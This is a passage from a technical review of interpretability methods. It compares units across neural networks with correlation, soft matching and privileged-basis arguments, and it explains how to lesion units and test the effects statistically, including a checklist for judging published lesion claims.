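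Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units, or 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. Model size cannot fully explain these differences, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size but has a much lower share. Larger models may still have fewer such units, a possibility that Gurnee and colleagues leave open.

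The matches were consistent across networks. For units above the threshold, the best correlation in the most similar network was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one. Matched units also tended to sit at similar depths, although the search covered all layers. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, whereas the activations of unmatched units were closer to a bell curve. Many matched units responded to a single word or letter, and 18 of the 26 letters had at least one such unit.

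Many of these units had near-duplicates in their own network, including 105 that responded to the marker for the beginning of a text. Best match is a good choice here because one-to-one assignment would leave some duplicates without a good partner if the next network had fewer of them.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 has no principled basis. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, show how much the results depend on it. They matched units in five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens, before lesioning the matched units.

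| Training steps | Units with excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Each increase of 0.1 in the threshold cuts the share of matched units by about half or more, so a percentage means little without its threshold. Training time makes less difference, since most of the matches were present a quarter of the way through training and over 80% of the matched units were still matched at the later checkpoints. The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT-2 small, because Nandan and colleagues counted matches with each network separately and then averaged the percentages.

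Both projects used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, which is small by current standards. Researchers usually have only one copy of a large model, and training several from different starting weights is expensive. Comparing models from different families avoids that cost, but these models often divide text into different tokens, which makes their activations hard to line up.

### Soft matching for layers of different sizes

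One-to-one assignment doesn't work if one layer has more units than the other. A researcher could leave out the surplus units, but then a very wide layer would seem similar to almost any other layer, because it has so many candidate matches.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solve this by letting a unit divide itself among several partners. Every unit in a layer of N₁ units gets a weight of 1/N₁, and every unit in the other layer gets 1/N₂. If Pₖₘ is the weight that unit k shares with unit m, the soft matching score is

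s = max Σₖₘ Pₖₘ rₖₘ

The maximum is over all ways of sharing the weights in which no share is negative and each unit's shares add up to its own weight. This is a transport problem, like finding the lowest total cost of shipping goods between warehouses. Here, the cost is higher between less similar units.

Suppose network 2 in the earlier example has a third unit, w, whose correlation is 0.1 with a and 0.7 with b. Units a and b now have a weight of 1/2 each, while u, v and w have 1/3 each. In the best solution, v shares all its weight with a, w shares all its weight with b, and u divides its weight equally between them:

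s = 0.8/3 + 0.7/3 + 0.9/6 + 0.85/6 ≈ 0.79

If the layers have the same number of units, the best solution is a one-to-one assignment, and s is the average correlation between paired units. Without w, s would be 1.65/2, or about 0.83.

An example from Khosla and Williams shows a problem with best match. Layers X and Y are unrelated and have three units each, while layer Z has six units, one copy of each unit in X and Y. If the researcher matches each unit in the smaller layer to a unit in Z, best match gives a perfect score of 1 both for X and Z and for Y and Z, even though X and Y score 0 with each other. Soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5, because half of the units in Z have no counterpart in X.

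Soft matching is better at comparing whole layers than at finding a particular unit's counterpart. It must assign all of each unit's weight, so even a unit with no real counterpart gets a partner. A researcher still has to check the correlation of each pair.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes a common view in neuroscience that strict methods such as soft matching are better at distinguishing between candidate mechanisms but worse at predicting one subject's responses from another's. When Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with fMRI responses, soft matching separated convolutional networks from transformers, while linear prediction from weighted combinations of units gave all four similar scores.

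### Whether networks share their units or only their geometry

Each unit is one axis of its layer's activation space. Two networks might learn the same geometry but divide it into units arbitrarily. If so, randomly rotated axes from one layer would match the other layer's units just as well as the original units do.

Khosla and Williams tested whether individual units match between networks by taking a layer from each of two trained networks and gradually rotating one of them from its own axes to a random set. CKA would stay the same under this rotation, but the soft matching score was highest before any rotation and fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in early and late convolutional layers, and in pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, pairs with different architectures, and pairs trained on different sets of photographs. The units therefore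 match better than chance in all these cases.

The same seems to be true of brains. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, a conference abstract by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), reports that axes are consistent between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. This also fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that soft matching separated families of image models better than Procrustes alignment, which can rotate the units.

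Units that match better than chance can still be far from a full match. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) trained pairs of image classifiers at different widths, up to 32 times the original, and matched their units one to one. The average correlation between matched units stayed almost constant and well below 1 as the networks got wider, whereas it would have approached 1 if wide networks converged on the same units. At all but the narrowest widths, trained pairs even matched less well than untrained pairs.

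The comparison with untrained networks is hard to interpret because random filters may mostly respond to simple properties such as brightness, which would make many of them correlate without any learning. The low correlations between trained networks are stronger evidence that more than one set of units can work well. These low correlations don't contradict Khosla and Williams, who asked only whether the real units match better than random mixtures.

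Brown and colleagues also tested whether a network could work equally well with any axes. They took a small classifier with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated a layer's weighted sums before the nonlinear function, froze the layer, and retrained the layers after it. Accuracy fell substantially, whereas in a network without nonlinear functions the next layer could have undone the rotation. Doing this to several early layers in turn hurt accuracy about as much as if those layers had never been trained. So the choice of axes matters a great deal within a network, although two networks can have different axes that work equally well.

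Some of the differences seem to start early in the network. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of layers from one trained network into another, froze them, and trained the rest from a new random start, the units in the two networks matched much better.

Axes probably matter because nonlinear functions act on each unit separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues say a layer has a "privileged basis" when there is an incentive for features to line up with individual units. They stress that features often don't line up despite this incentive.

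Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, under some conditions, networks with shared geometry must also share units. Suppose that in two consecutive layers, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's weighted sums exactly into the other's. A unit that replaces negative sums with zero puts a bend in the next layer's response where the unit's sum crosses zero. A linear map can neither create nor remove a bend, so both networks must have bends at the same inputs, and their units must therefore match, apart from differences in scale.

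This applies only to units that the task uses, meaning that some inputs fall on either side of zero and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight. If d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design could reach the same performance, then

share of matching units ≥ m/d

For example, if a task needs at least 48 used units in a layer of 64, at least 75% of the units have to match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions, since real networks are almost never exact linear transformations of each other. If a layer is much wider than its task needs, m/d is small and the theorem guarantees a match for only a small fraction of the units. That may be why the very wide classifiers in Brown and colleagues' experiments didn't match any better than narrower ones.

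By the same argument, units should also match poorly where no nonlinear function acts on them one at a time. An example is the residual stream of a language model, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In *SharedSAE* (2026), the median best correlation between individual dimensions of the residual stream in different language models was only 0.14. This result is little evidence about the units in feed-forward layers, which have their own nonlinear functions.

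The same paper matches directions instead of dimensions, using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions chosen from a large set. Matching two autoencoders trained from different random starts on the same language model gave a correlation of 0.770 with best match and 0.871 with mutual nearest neighbours, which is higher because the mutual rule drops doubtful pairs. Neither figure can be compared with the earlier 0.14, because both autoencoders used activations from a single model.

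### What a failed match means

When a unit has no good match in the other network, that network may not have learned the feature the unit tracks, or it may represent the feature with several units. The two invented networks from the beginning illustrate the second case. Network A's dog unit has correlations of 0.82 and 0.69 with the two units of network B, but a correlation of 1 with the right combination of them. If more units shared the signal, each correlation could be much lower.

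A researcher can try to distinguish the two cases by predicting the unmatched unit from a weighted combination of the other network's units. The researcher must test the prediction on photographs that weren't used to choose the weights, because a combination of enough units can fit almost anything. If the prediction is good, the other network has the feature but spreads it over several units.

Li and colleagues ran a version of this test with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first convolutional layer, predicting each unit in the other network took an average of 4.7 units and gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, it took an average of 2.5 units and gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372. Many units in these layers that have no single counterpart in the other network therefore seem to correspond to a small group of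 its units.

In the last three convolutional layers, the errors were between 0.434 and 0.484 even without a penalty. The heaviest penalty, which leaves a map very little to predict from, gave errors of about 0.48 to 0.52 across the five layers, so the unpenalised maps weren't much better. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features were missing or whether training had found poor maps, so the reason for failure is least clear in the layers with the most failed matches.

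A match can also fail because of how the researcher searched. The photographs may contain too few examples of what the unit responds to, or the counterpart may be in a layer the researcher didn't search. The sign of the correlation also matters. Network A's cat unit has a correlation of −0.90 with the first unit of network B, which is least active for the cat. Searching for the highest positive correlation would miss this relationship, but ignoring signs would pair two units that respond in opposite ways.

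An unmatched unit may still be important to its own network. The four networks trained by Li and colleagues were almost equally accurate even though many of their units had no close counterpart in the others, so each network may depend on units that the others lack. If a small group of units in another network predicts the unmatched unit well, the equivalent lesion there removes the direction that the group represents. Lesioning just the most similar unit would remove only part of the signal and could damage other signals that unit carries.

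## How to lesion a unit and measure the effect

A lesion fixes a unit's activation at a chosen value, c. To measure the damage to an image classifier, researchers usually use the loss. For one photograph, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The lesion effect is the change in the average:

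lesion effect = mean loss with the unit fixed at c − mean loss of the intact network

A positive effect means the lesion reduced performance. The size of the effect depends on c, the photographs and the measure of performance. A poor choice of c can make a unit that carries no information look essential.

### Carrying out the lesion

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the test photographs through the intact network, and save the answer and the loss for each one.
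2. Choose c. If c depends on data, use other photographs for this step.
3. Overwrite the unit's activation with c after the nonlinear function, so that later layers receive c.
4. Run the same test photographs again with every weight unchanged, and subtract the first mean loss from the second.

The averages alone would give the lesion effect, but the individual results are needed later to judge whether a small effect is noise.

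In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) overwrote activations rather than weights, which lets the researcher choose the value at which a unit is fixed. Setting a unit's incoming weights to zero also stops it from responding to the input, but the unit then outputs f(b), where f is its activation function and b is its bias. If f is a ReLU and b is 3, the researcher has unintentionally fixed the unit at 3.

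To lesion a unit in a convolutional layer, the researcher overwrites its whole feature map. In networks with skip connections, a layer's output is added to an earlier signal. Overwriting the map before this addition removes only the layer's contribution, while overwriting it afterward also removes the earlier signal.

### Choosing the replacement value

To lesion a unit, researchers usually replace its activation with one of four values: zero, its mean activation, its activation on another randomly chosen input, or the constant that least harms the network's performance. A hypothetical unit that outputs 8 for dogs and 0 for everything else shows how these differ. One photograph in four in the dataset shows a dog, and the rest of the network converts the activation a into a probability of "dog", 1/(1 + e^(4 − a)). The intact network therefore gives the correct answer a probability of 98% on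 every photograph.

| Replacement | c | Mean loss | Lesion effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | – | 0.02 | – | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Mean | 2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 75% |
| Another input | 0 or 8 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 62.5% |
| Least harm | 2.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 75% |

With c at 2.90, the network gives every photograph a 25% chance of showing a dog, which is the best possible guess without the unit's information. The effect of 0.54 therefore comes only from removing that information. The other three values also give the rest of the network false information. For example, when a cat photograph gets the value 8 from a dog photograph, the network gives it a 98% chance of showing a dog.

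Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the misleading part "spoofing". Spoofing can make the network treat one input as another, as with the cat. It can also create a combination of activations that never occurred in training, so that later layers receive conflicting signals and produce nonsense. This second effect can be severe even if the unit's function is trivial.

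Li and Janson prove that no replacement that ignores the input can do less harm than the best constant. The mean loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If another value gives a larger effect than the best constant, the excess must therefore come from spoofing.

In the example, fixing the unit at its mean does less harm than fixing it at zero, but a small change to the network would reverse this. If the rest of the network answered "dog" whenever the activation was above 1, fixing the unit at its mean of 2 would produce "dog" for every photograph and an accuracy of 25%, compared with 75% for zero. The mean is an unusual value for this unit because no photograph makes it output 2.

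Morcos and colleagues found the same order in real networks. In an appendix, they lesioned growing numbers of feature maps in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They fixed the maps either at zero or at their mean, calculated separately for each position in the map. Zeroing did significantly less damage, so they used zero in all their other lesions. A plausible reason is that their units replaced negative totals with zero, making zero a common output, but they did not test this. They also lesioned many maps at once in this comparison, so it is weaker evidence about single units.

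### Replacement values in transformers

In transformers, the design behind most language models, setting an activation to zero can do far more damage than setting it to its mean. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a few very large activations in the residual stream. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while a typical activation is about 0.2. Setting just four of them to zero cut average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no damage, so the number of lesions can't explain the drop.

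These are single activations at particular words or punctuation marks, not whole units, but they show that "necessary" can mean two things. The network needs them to be large but not to vary with the input. This report's definition of a lesion only requires fixing them at their means, and by that test they are unnecessary. Setting a unit to zero is the right way to test whether an engineer could delete it from the network.

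Li and Janson compared replacement values across GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and its 12 feed-forward blocks. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They also tried a matched input, the same sentence with different names, which many researchers prefer because it changes little else.

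| Replacement | Mean lesion effect | Rank correlation with matched input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Another input | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Matched input | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Least harm | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

The choice affects both which components look important and how important they look. For the median component, the least-harm constant gave only 11% of the effect of zeroing and 33% of the effect of the mean. The gap may be much smaller for single units, because a unit outputs only one number, while Li and Janson could adjust all of the dozens or hundreds of numbers that a head or block outputs. The matched input isn't a perfect standard either, because it preserves some information about the original sentence.

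*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found that replacing a component's output with zero does more damage than replacing it with its mean. When the removed components were set to zero, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. This is probably because all components read from and write to the same residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that the task needs.

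The replacement value makes almost no difference when a unit's activations centre on zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) lesioned random sets of units inside attention heads, where most units' activations centre on zero. When they lesioned half of these units in Mistral 7B, a language model, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 48% using zero, 50% using the mean, and 51% using each unit's most common value, an alternative they proposed. In an image transformer, all three values lowered accuracy from 80% to 48% or 49%.

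Replacing activations with ones from other inputs did much worse in Mistral 7B, with accuracies between 18% and 27%. But Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacements from random characters, random tokens or generated text, and activations from ordinary text might do less damage.

### Finding the least-harm constant

For a single unit, a researcher can try a few dozen values across the unit's usual range and keep the best. For a component with many outputs, researchers usually start at the mean and use gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the values to lower the loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, runs up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate data hasn't improved for 150 steps.

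The photographs used to choose the constant c need to include every class the unit might help to separate. If they all show dogs, the least-harm constant for the invented unit is a high value that always signals "dog". The lesion then doesn't hurt performance on dog photographs, although the network has lost its only means of telling dogs from other things. Using the mean as the constant has the same problem. It's safer to choose c on a mixed set and then measure the effect on each class separately.

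To test whether the network uses a unit's information, a researcher should therefore try fixing the unit at zero, at its mean and at the constant that does the least harm. If all three have a large effect, the choice of value probably doesn't explain it. If only zero does, the network may just depend on the unit staying near its usual level.

### Choosing an outcome measure

Accuracy is easy to understand but changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Suppose a lesion lowers the probability of the correct answer for a dog photograph from 0.90 to 0.55. The answer is still right, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss rises by 0.49.

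The loss can hide changes too. Suppose the intact network also mistakes a photographed cat for a dog, giving "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.10, and the lesion changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The loss for this photograph falls by 1.50. The mean loss over the two photographs falls by about 0.51, so the lesion seems to help even though it made the network less certain about both.

To measure how much the network's behaviour changes, whether for better or worse, a researcher can compare the two sets of output probabilities. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

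KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the intact network's probability for a class, q is the lesioned network's probability, and the sum runs over the classes. If the remaining probability for the dog photograph also goes to "cat", the KL divergence is 0.29 for both photographs. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether a lesion improved performance.

Li and Janson prefer this measure, partly because it needs less data in language tasks. The intact model gives a probability for every possible next word, while a text contains only one. They add that a component may lower performance on one task because it helps on others. Removing such a component looks like an improvement when outputs are compared with correct answers, but comparing them with the intact network's outputs treats the removal as a change that an explanation of the network should include.

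Per-class accuracy can reveal a specialised unit that average accuracy hides, but it is measured on fewer photographs. With 100 photographs per class, a 3-point drop is a net change of three photographs. The researcher should also check which classes the network wrongly predicts after the lesion. A lesion that makes the network predict "cat" more often will reduce accuracy on dogs and raise it on cats, even if the unit does nothing specific to dogs.

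### Single and cumulative lesions

Lesioning one unit measures what it contributes while all the other units still work. In a cumulative lesion, the researcher removes more and more units and plots accuracy against the number removed. Because the order of removal matters, Morcos and colleagues repeated each curve with 10 random orders. The curves start at the intact network's accuracy and end at chance.

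As more units were lesioned, accuracy usually fell faster in networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels than in networks trained on true labels. The comparison used accuracy on the training photographs, because networks trained on random labels can't do well on new ones. Among 200 networks trained on the real CIFAR-10 labels, the five whose accuracy dropped least from training to new photographs also withstood lesions better than the five whose accuracy dropped most.

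These curves measure the whole network's tolerance for damage and provide little information about any particular unit. The choice of c also becomes a bigger problem when many units are lesioned, because one slightly unusual value may do no harm, but hundreds of them can push later layers far outside their normal range. Single lesions, however, can miss a unit whose information another unit duplicates.

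### Lesions with and without retraining

Retraining after a lesion tests whether the network can learn to work without the unit, so the weights should stay frozen if the goal is to measure what the trained network depends on.

Training a network from the start to tolerate missing units doesn't answer that question either, because the lesion effects, though more accurate, describe a different network. Dropout, a common training technique, sets random units to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat zero as a sign of missing information. Li and Janson point out that it also encourages networks to spread the same information over many units. In small digit classifiers that Morcos and colleagues trained with dropout, accuracy on the training set barely fell until the fraction of lesioned units exceeded the fraction dropped in training.

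### Comparing with other units

Almost any lesion does some damage, so the effect of lesioning the chosen units should be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is the effect of lesioning random units from the same network. The random units should match the chosen ones in number, because more lesions usually do more damage. They should also match in layer, because Morcos and colleagues found that lesions in early layers did more harm than lesions in later ones in all three of their network designs. Finally, they should match in activity, because fixing a highly active unit at zero changes the input to the next layer more than fixing a less active one.

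If a researcher lesions 199 matched random sets of units and three of those lesions do at least as much damage as lesioning the chosen set, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02. For a single unit in a layer of 64, the natural comparison is with lesioning each of the other 63.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built such a control into their measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy with a random set lesioned − accuracy with the chosen set lesioned) / accuracy of the intact network

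They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to choose the components that repeatedly seemed important, then tested the lesions on 200 others. Their random sets matched the chosen ones in number and type of component but not in layer. They used zero as the replacement value, a choice they call arbitrary, and reached the same conclusions with the mean.

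Most of the chosen sets did more damage than random ones. A second control was to lesion the sets chosen for other tasks. When the sets consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than the other tasks' sets did, on average. For sets of individual feed-forward units, the difference was 29.4 points. (Both figures are for one of the two selection methods tested.) Comparing a set with random ones can therefore show that it matters without showing that it matters for one task in particular.

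### Choosing and testing on separate data

Testing units on the same photographs used to choose them exaggerates their effects. Suppose none of 64 units has a real effect on accuracy, but each lesion changes whether 25 of 1,000 answers are correct, with gains and losses equally likely. The measured drop in accuracy then varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The largest of the 64 drops will typically be about 1.2 points, which could be mistaken for a real effect. On new photographs, the same unit's drop will be zero on average.

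A researcher who tests all 64 units also needs a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.0008. Testing each unit on each of ten classes makes 640 tests and lowers the threshold to about 0.00008. The correction isn't needed if the researcher chooses one unit using the first set of photographs and tests only that unit on the second.

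Changing the replacement value or outcome measure until a result passes the test is also a form of repeated testing, and it is harder to detect in a published paper. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers should state falsifiable hypotheses and the results they would expect if those hypotheses were wrong. For a lesion, this means fixing the units, the value of c and the outcome measure before looking at the test data.

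### Whether a small drop is noise

On 73,000 validation images, a 0.2-point drop in accuracy is a net loss of 146 correct answers. Whether that could be chance depends on how many answers changed. Let w be the number of images the lesion made newly wrong and r the number it made newly right. Images whose answers stayed right or stayed wrong don't help to decide whether the lesion does more harm than good. If it had no overall tendency to help or hurt, w and r would be about equal, and McNemar's test measures how far they are from that:

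z = (w − r) / √(w + r)

Here are three invented lesions with the same 0.2-point drop:

| Newly wrong (w) | Newly right (r) | Net loss | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 254 | 146 | 5.71 | below 0.0000001 |
| 2,573 | 2,427 | 146 | 2.06 | 0.04 |
| 5,073 | 4,927 | 146 | 1.46 | 0.14 |

The first drop is very unlikely to be chance. The second is significant at the 5% level if the researcher tested only this unit, but not after correcting for 64 units. The third could easily be chance, because 10,000 answers changed and nearly half of the changes were improvements. That lesion clearly affects the network, but there is no good evidence that it reduces accuracy.

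The two accuracies alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart. A test that treats them as results from separate sets of images, with an accuracy of about 75%, gives a z of only 0.88 in all three cases. It misses even the first drop because it includes the variation between easy and hard images, which is the same in both runs.

For small counts, an exact calculation is better. If a lesion makes nine photographs newly wrong and two newly right, the p-value is the chance that 11 coin tosses split at least that unevenly, or 0.065. To test for a change in loss, the researcher can subtract each image's intact loss from its lesioned loss and test whether the average difference is zero. All these tests assume the images are independent, so many near-identical frames from one video would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

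With enough images, a negligible effect can also pass a significance test. The 95% confidence interval for the first lesion runs from about 0.13 to 0.27 points. That drop is reliable, but it's no reason to single out this unit if most units in the layer cause a similar drop when lesioned.

### A checklist for published lesion claims

- Does the paper state the replacement value, and does the result hold for at least one other value?
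- Did the researchers calculate that value on inputs that include every class or task the unit might help to separate?
- Does the outcome measure fit the claim? A claim about dogs needs accuracy on dogs and on the other classes, not only an average.
- Did the weights stay frozen after the lesion?
- How much damage do other units do when they match the lesioned ones in number, layer and activity?
- If the paper claims a specialised role, do lesions chosen for other classes or tasks do less damage to this one?
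- Did the researchers choose the units on one set of inputs and measure the effect on another?
- How many units, classes, replacement values and outcome measures did they try, and did they correct for all of them?
- For a small drop in accuracy, does the paper report how many answers became wrong and how many became right?
- Does the effect recur in other trained copies of the network, or does the claim apply to only one?

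## Whether similarity scores predict lesion effects

Lesioning units one at a time is slow. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward units, so measuring each unit's lesion effect requires running the test text through the model 36,864 times, and another 36,864 times for each additional replacement value. A researcher can compute similarity scores for all the units from one recording of the intact model. If these scores predicted lesion effects, the researcher could lesion only the most promising units.

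Researchers can test this directly by computing a similarity score and a lesion effect for every unit and correlating the two. The squared correlation, R², is the share of the variation in lesion effects that similarity accounts for. The result may depend on whether the researcher compares the units with a feature of the input, a brain region or another network.

### Units that resemble a known feature

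In *Identifying specular highlights*, Prokott and Fleming (2022) ran this check on a network that takes an image and produces a second image containing only the specular highlights, the bright reflections of a light source on a glossy surface. They trained it on 156,885 computer-generated images of wavy surfaces, many with bright textures easily mistaken for highlights. They then removed some connections between layers to make the network's output more like the answers of human observers, and studied one of the resulting networks, which has 177 units.

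For each unit, they computed a dissimilarity matrix over 4,500 images and compared it with the matrices of 34 candidate features in seven categories. The features ranged from simple ones, such as edges in the image, to complex ones, such as the angle between the surface and the light. Units resembling edge features appeared even in the deeper intermediate layers, while units resembling surface geometry appeared only near the output.

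Prokott and Fleming then lesioned each unit by setting its weights to zero. They measured the loss on 15,000 images, and how well the network's answers correlated with human judgements of 720 individual pixels. Similarity to a category of features barely predicted either measure. The highest R² was 0.03, between similarity to edge features and the loss.

Even that figure could be due to chance. Of the 177 units, 55 were "dead", leaving 122 working units. Seven categories with two outcome measures make 14 correlations. If all 14 true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, the highest R² would still typically be about 0.03. A modest relationship is also possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0 to 0.34, which allows an R² of up to 0.12. The dead units can't explain the low figure, because counting them as zero on both measures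 would, if anything, have raised the correlation.

Prokott and Fleming infer that the network depends roughly equally on all the kinds of unit they found, which goes further than the evidence. R² would also be near zero if the network depended mostly on a handful of units from different categories and very little on the rest.

A separate test supports Prokott and Fleming's conclusion about geometry. They rotated the highlights in 1,000 images so that they no longer fitted the surface, which makes people less likely to see it as glossy. The network's error rose only slightly. It therefore seems to rely little on the fit between highlights and surface, which is consistent with the finding that units resembling geometric features were not especially important. Other networks may differ, since particular classes of unit mattered more than others in earlier work that Prokott and Fleming cite.

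The relationship may be weak partly because the similarity score leaves out much of what determines a lesion effect. The effect depends on the size of the unit's activations and on the weights that carry its signal to the next layer, but the score measures neither. Making the activations 100 times larger, for example, doesn't change the correlation between the unit's matrix and a feature's matrix. Many units also resembled the same simple features, so when one was lesioned, others may have supplied similar information.

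### Units that predict a brain region

A researcher can also score units by how much they help predict a brain recording. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle did this for the fusiform face area, a region of the human visual cortex that responds strongly to faces. They modeled one person's average response in this region to each of 1,000 photographs as a weighted sum of the 4,096 units in AlexNet's layer fc6, which comes after the convolutional layers.

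Prince and colleagues chose the weights using ridge regression and lasso regression. Ridge regression penalises squared weights, so it tends to spread the weight over many units, and it allows negative weights. Lasso regression penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many to exactly zero, and they also required the rest to be positive. On another 1,000 photographs, the two regressions predicted the region's responses about equally well.

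For each regression, they fixed the 1% of units with the largest absolute weights (41 units) at zero and measured the drop in accuracy for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If both regressions had picked out units with the same function, the two lesions should have impaired the same classes. But the correlation between the two sets of drops was only 0.149, so either set accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The lasso lesion most impaired classes such as trombone and balance beam, whose photographs contain faces, while the ridge lesion most impaired classes such as container ship and pole.

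Negative weights may explain why lesioning units selected for faces can impair the recognition of ships. Suppose unit 1 responds to faces and ships, while unit 2 responds only to ships. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives a perfect face signal, so the regression gives both units equally large weights, one positive and one negative. A researcher who ignores the sign will then lesion unit 2 as if it were a face unit and impair the recognition of ships. Lasso regression with positive weights can't subtract one unit from another.

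The correlation of 0.149 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random sets of 41 units would share 0.41 units on average, and Prince and colleagues don't report how strongly the accuracy drops from lesioning such sets correlate. Noise also lowers the correlation. They measured the drops on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs per class, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy by 2 points. Lesioning 1% of a layer may not move it much further. A researcher could estimate how high a correlation to expect by measuring the same lesion's accuracy drops on two halves of the photographs and correlating them.

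The two lesions may also differ in strength. Ridge regression usually spreads its weight across so many units that the top 41 account for little of its prediction, while the top 41 units in a lasso regression may account for most of the lasso's prediction.

The experiment nevertheless shows that predicting a brain region's activity well doesn't determine which units to lesion. Prince and colleagues expect sparse, positive weights to be the better guide. Damage to the fusiform face area impairs face perception in people. This fits the lasso lesion better, but a few example classes from one person's data are weak evidence.

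Grujičić and Illari raise the same problem more generally in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*. A weighted sum of a network's units, or "synthetic neuron", can imitate a real neuron, but the network may not use that sum to recognise objects. They see more promise in comparisons that include an intervention. For example, Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that drove neurons in a monkey's visual cortex beyond their usual maximum, and Sexton and Love replaced the activations in a network layer with brain data. Grujičić and Illari conclude that these experiments improve prediction and control of brain responses but don't yet explain object recognition, because attempts to assign operations to particular parts contradict one another.

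### The same outputs from different hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically how a network's function and its internal geometry can vary independently. They analyse a two-layer network without nonlinear functions. If x is the input, the hidden layer's activations are h = W₁x and the output is y = W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q, and W₂ by the inverse of Q, leaves the output unchanged:

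(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations change from h to Qh, which generally changes the distances between them unless Q is a rotation or reflection. Changing only W₂ has the opposite effect, altering the output but not the hidden layer.

Braun and colleagues did not run lesions, but a small example shows what their argument implies about lesion effects. The two-unit layer described earlier outputs (1, 0) for input A, (0, 1) for input B and (1, 1) for input C. Suppose the network's output is the activation of unit 1, so W₂ is (1, 0). Lesioning a unit means fixing its activation at its mean. The lesion effect is the mean squared change in the output, which equals the unit's variance times its squared outgoing weight.

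| Network | Squared distances (AB, AC, BC) | Outputs (A, B, C) | Effect of lesioning unit 1 | Effect of lesioning unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Rescaled | 100.01, 100, 0.01 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| New output weights | 2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.22 |

In the rescaled network, unit 1 is ten times smaller and its outgoing weight ten times larger, while unit 2 is ten times larger. Almost all the distance in the layer now comes from unit 2, which doesn't affect the output. The correlation between the old and new distances is only 0.5, but the lesion effects haven't changed. Rotation keeps every distance and every output the same, but lesioning either unit now changes the output. In the last network, the output copies unit 2 instead of unit 1, so the lesion effects swap even though the hidden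 layer is identical to the original.

Trained networks may not use all of this freedom. Braun and colleagues show that it shrinks if a network has to withstand small random errors in its weights. Errors in W₂ do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in W₁ do more damage when the weights in W₂ are large. If the errors are suitably scaled, the expected loss rises with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

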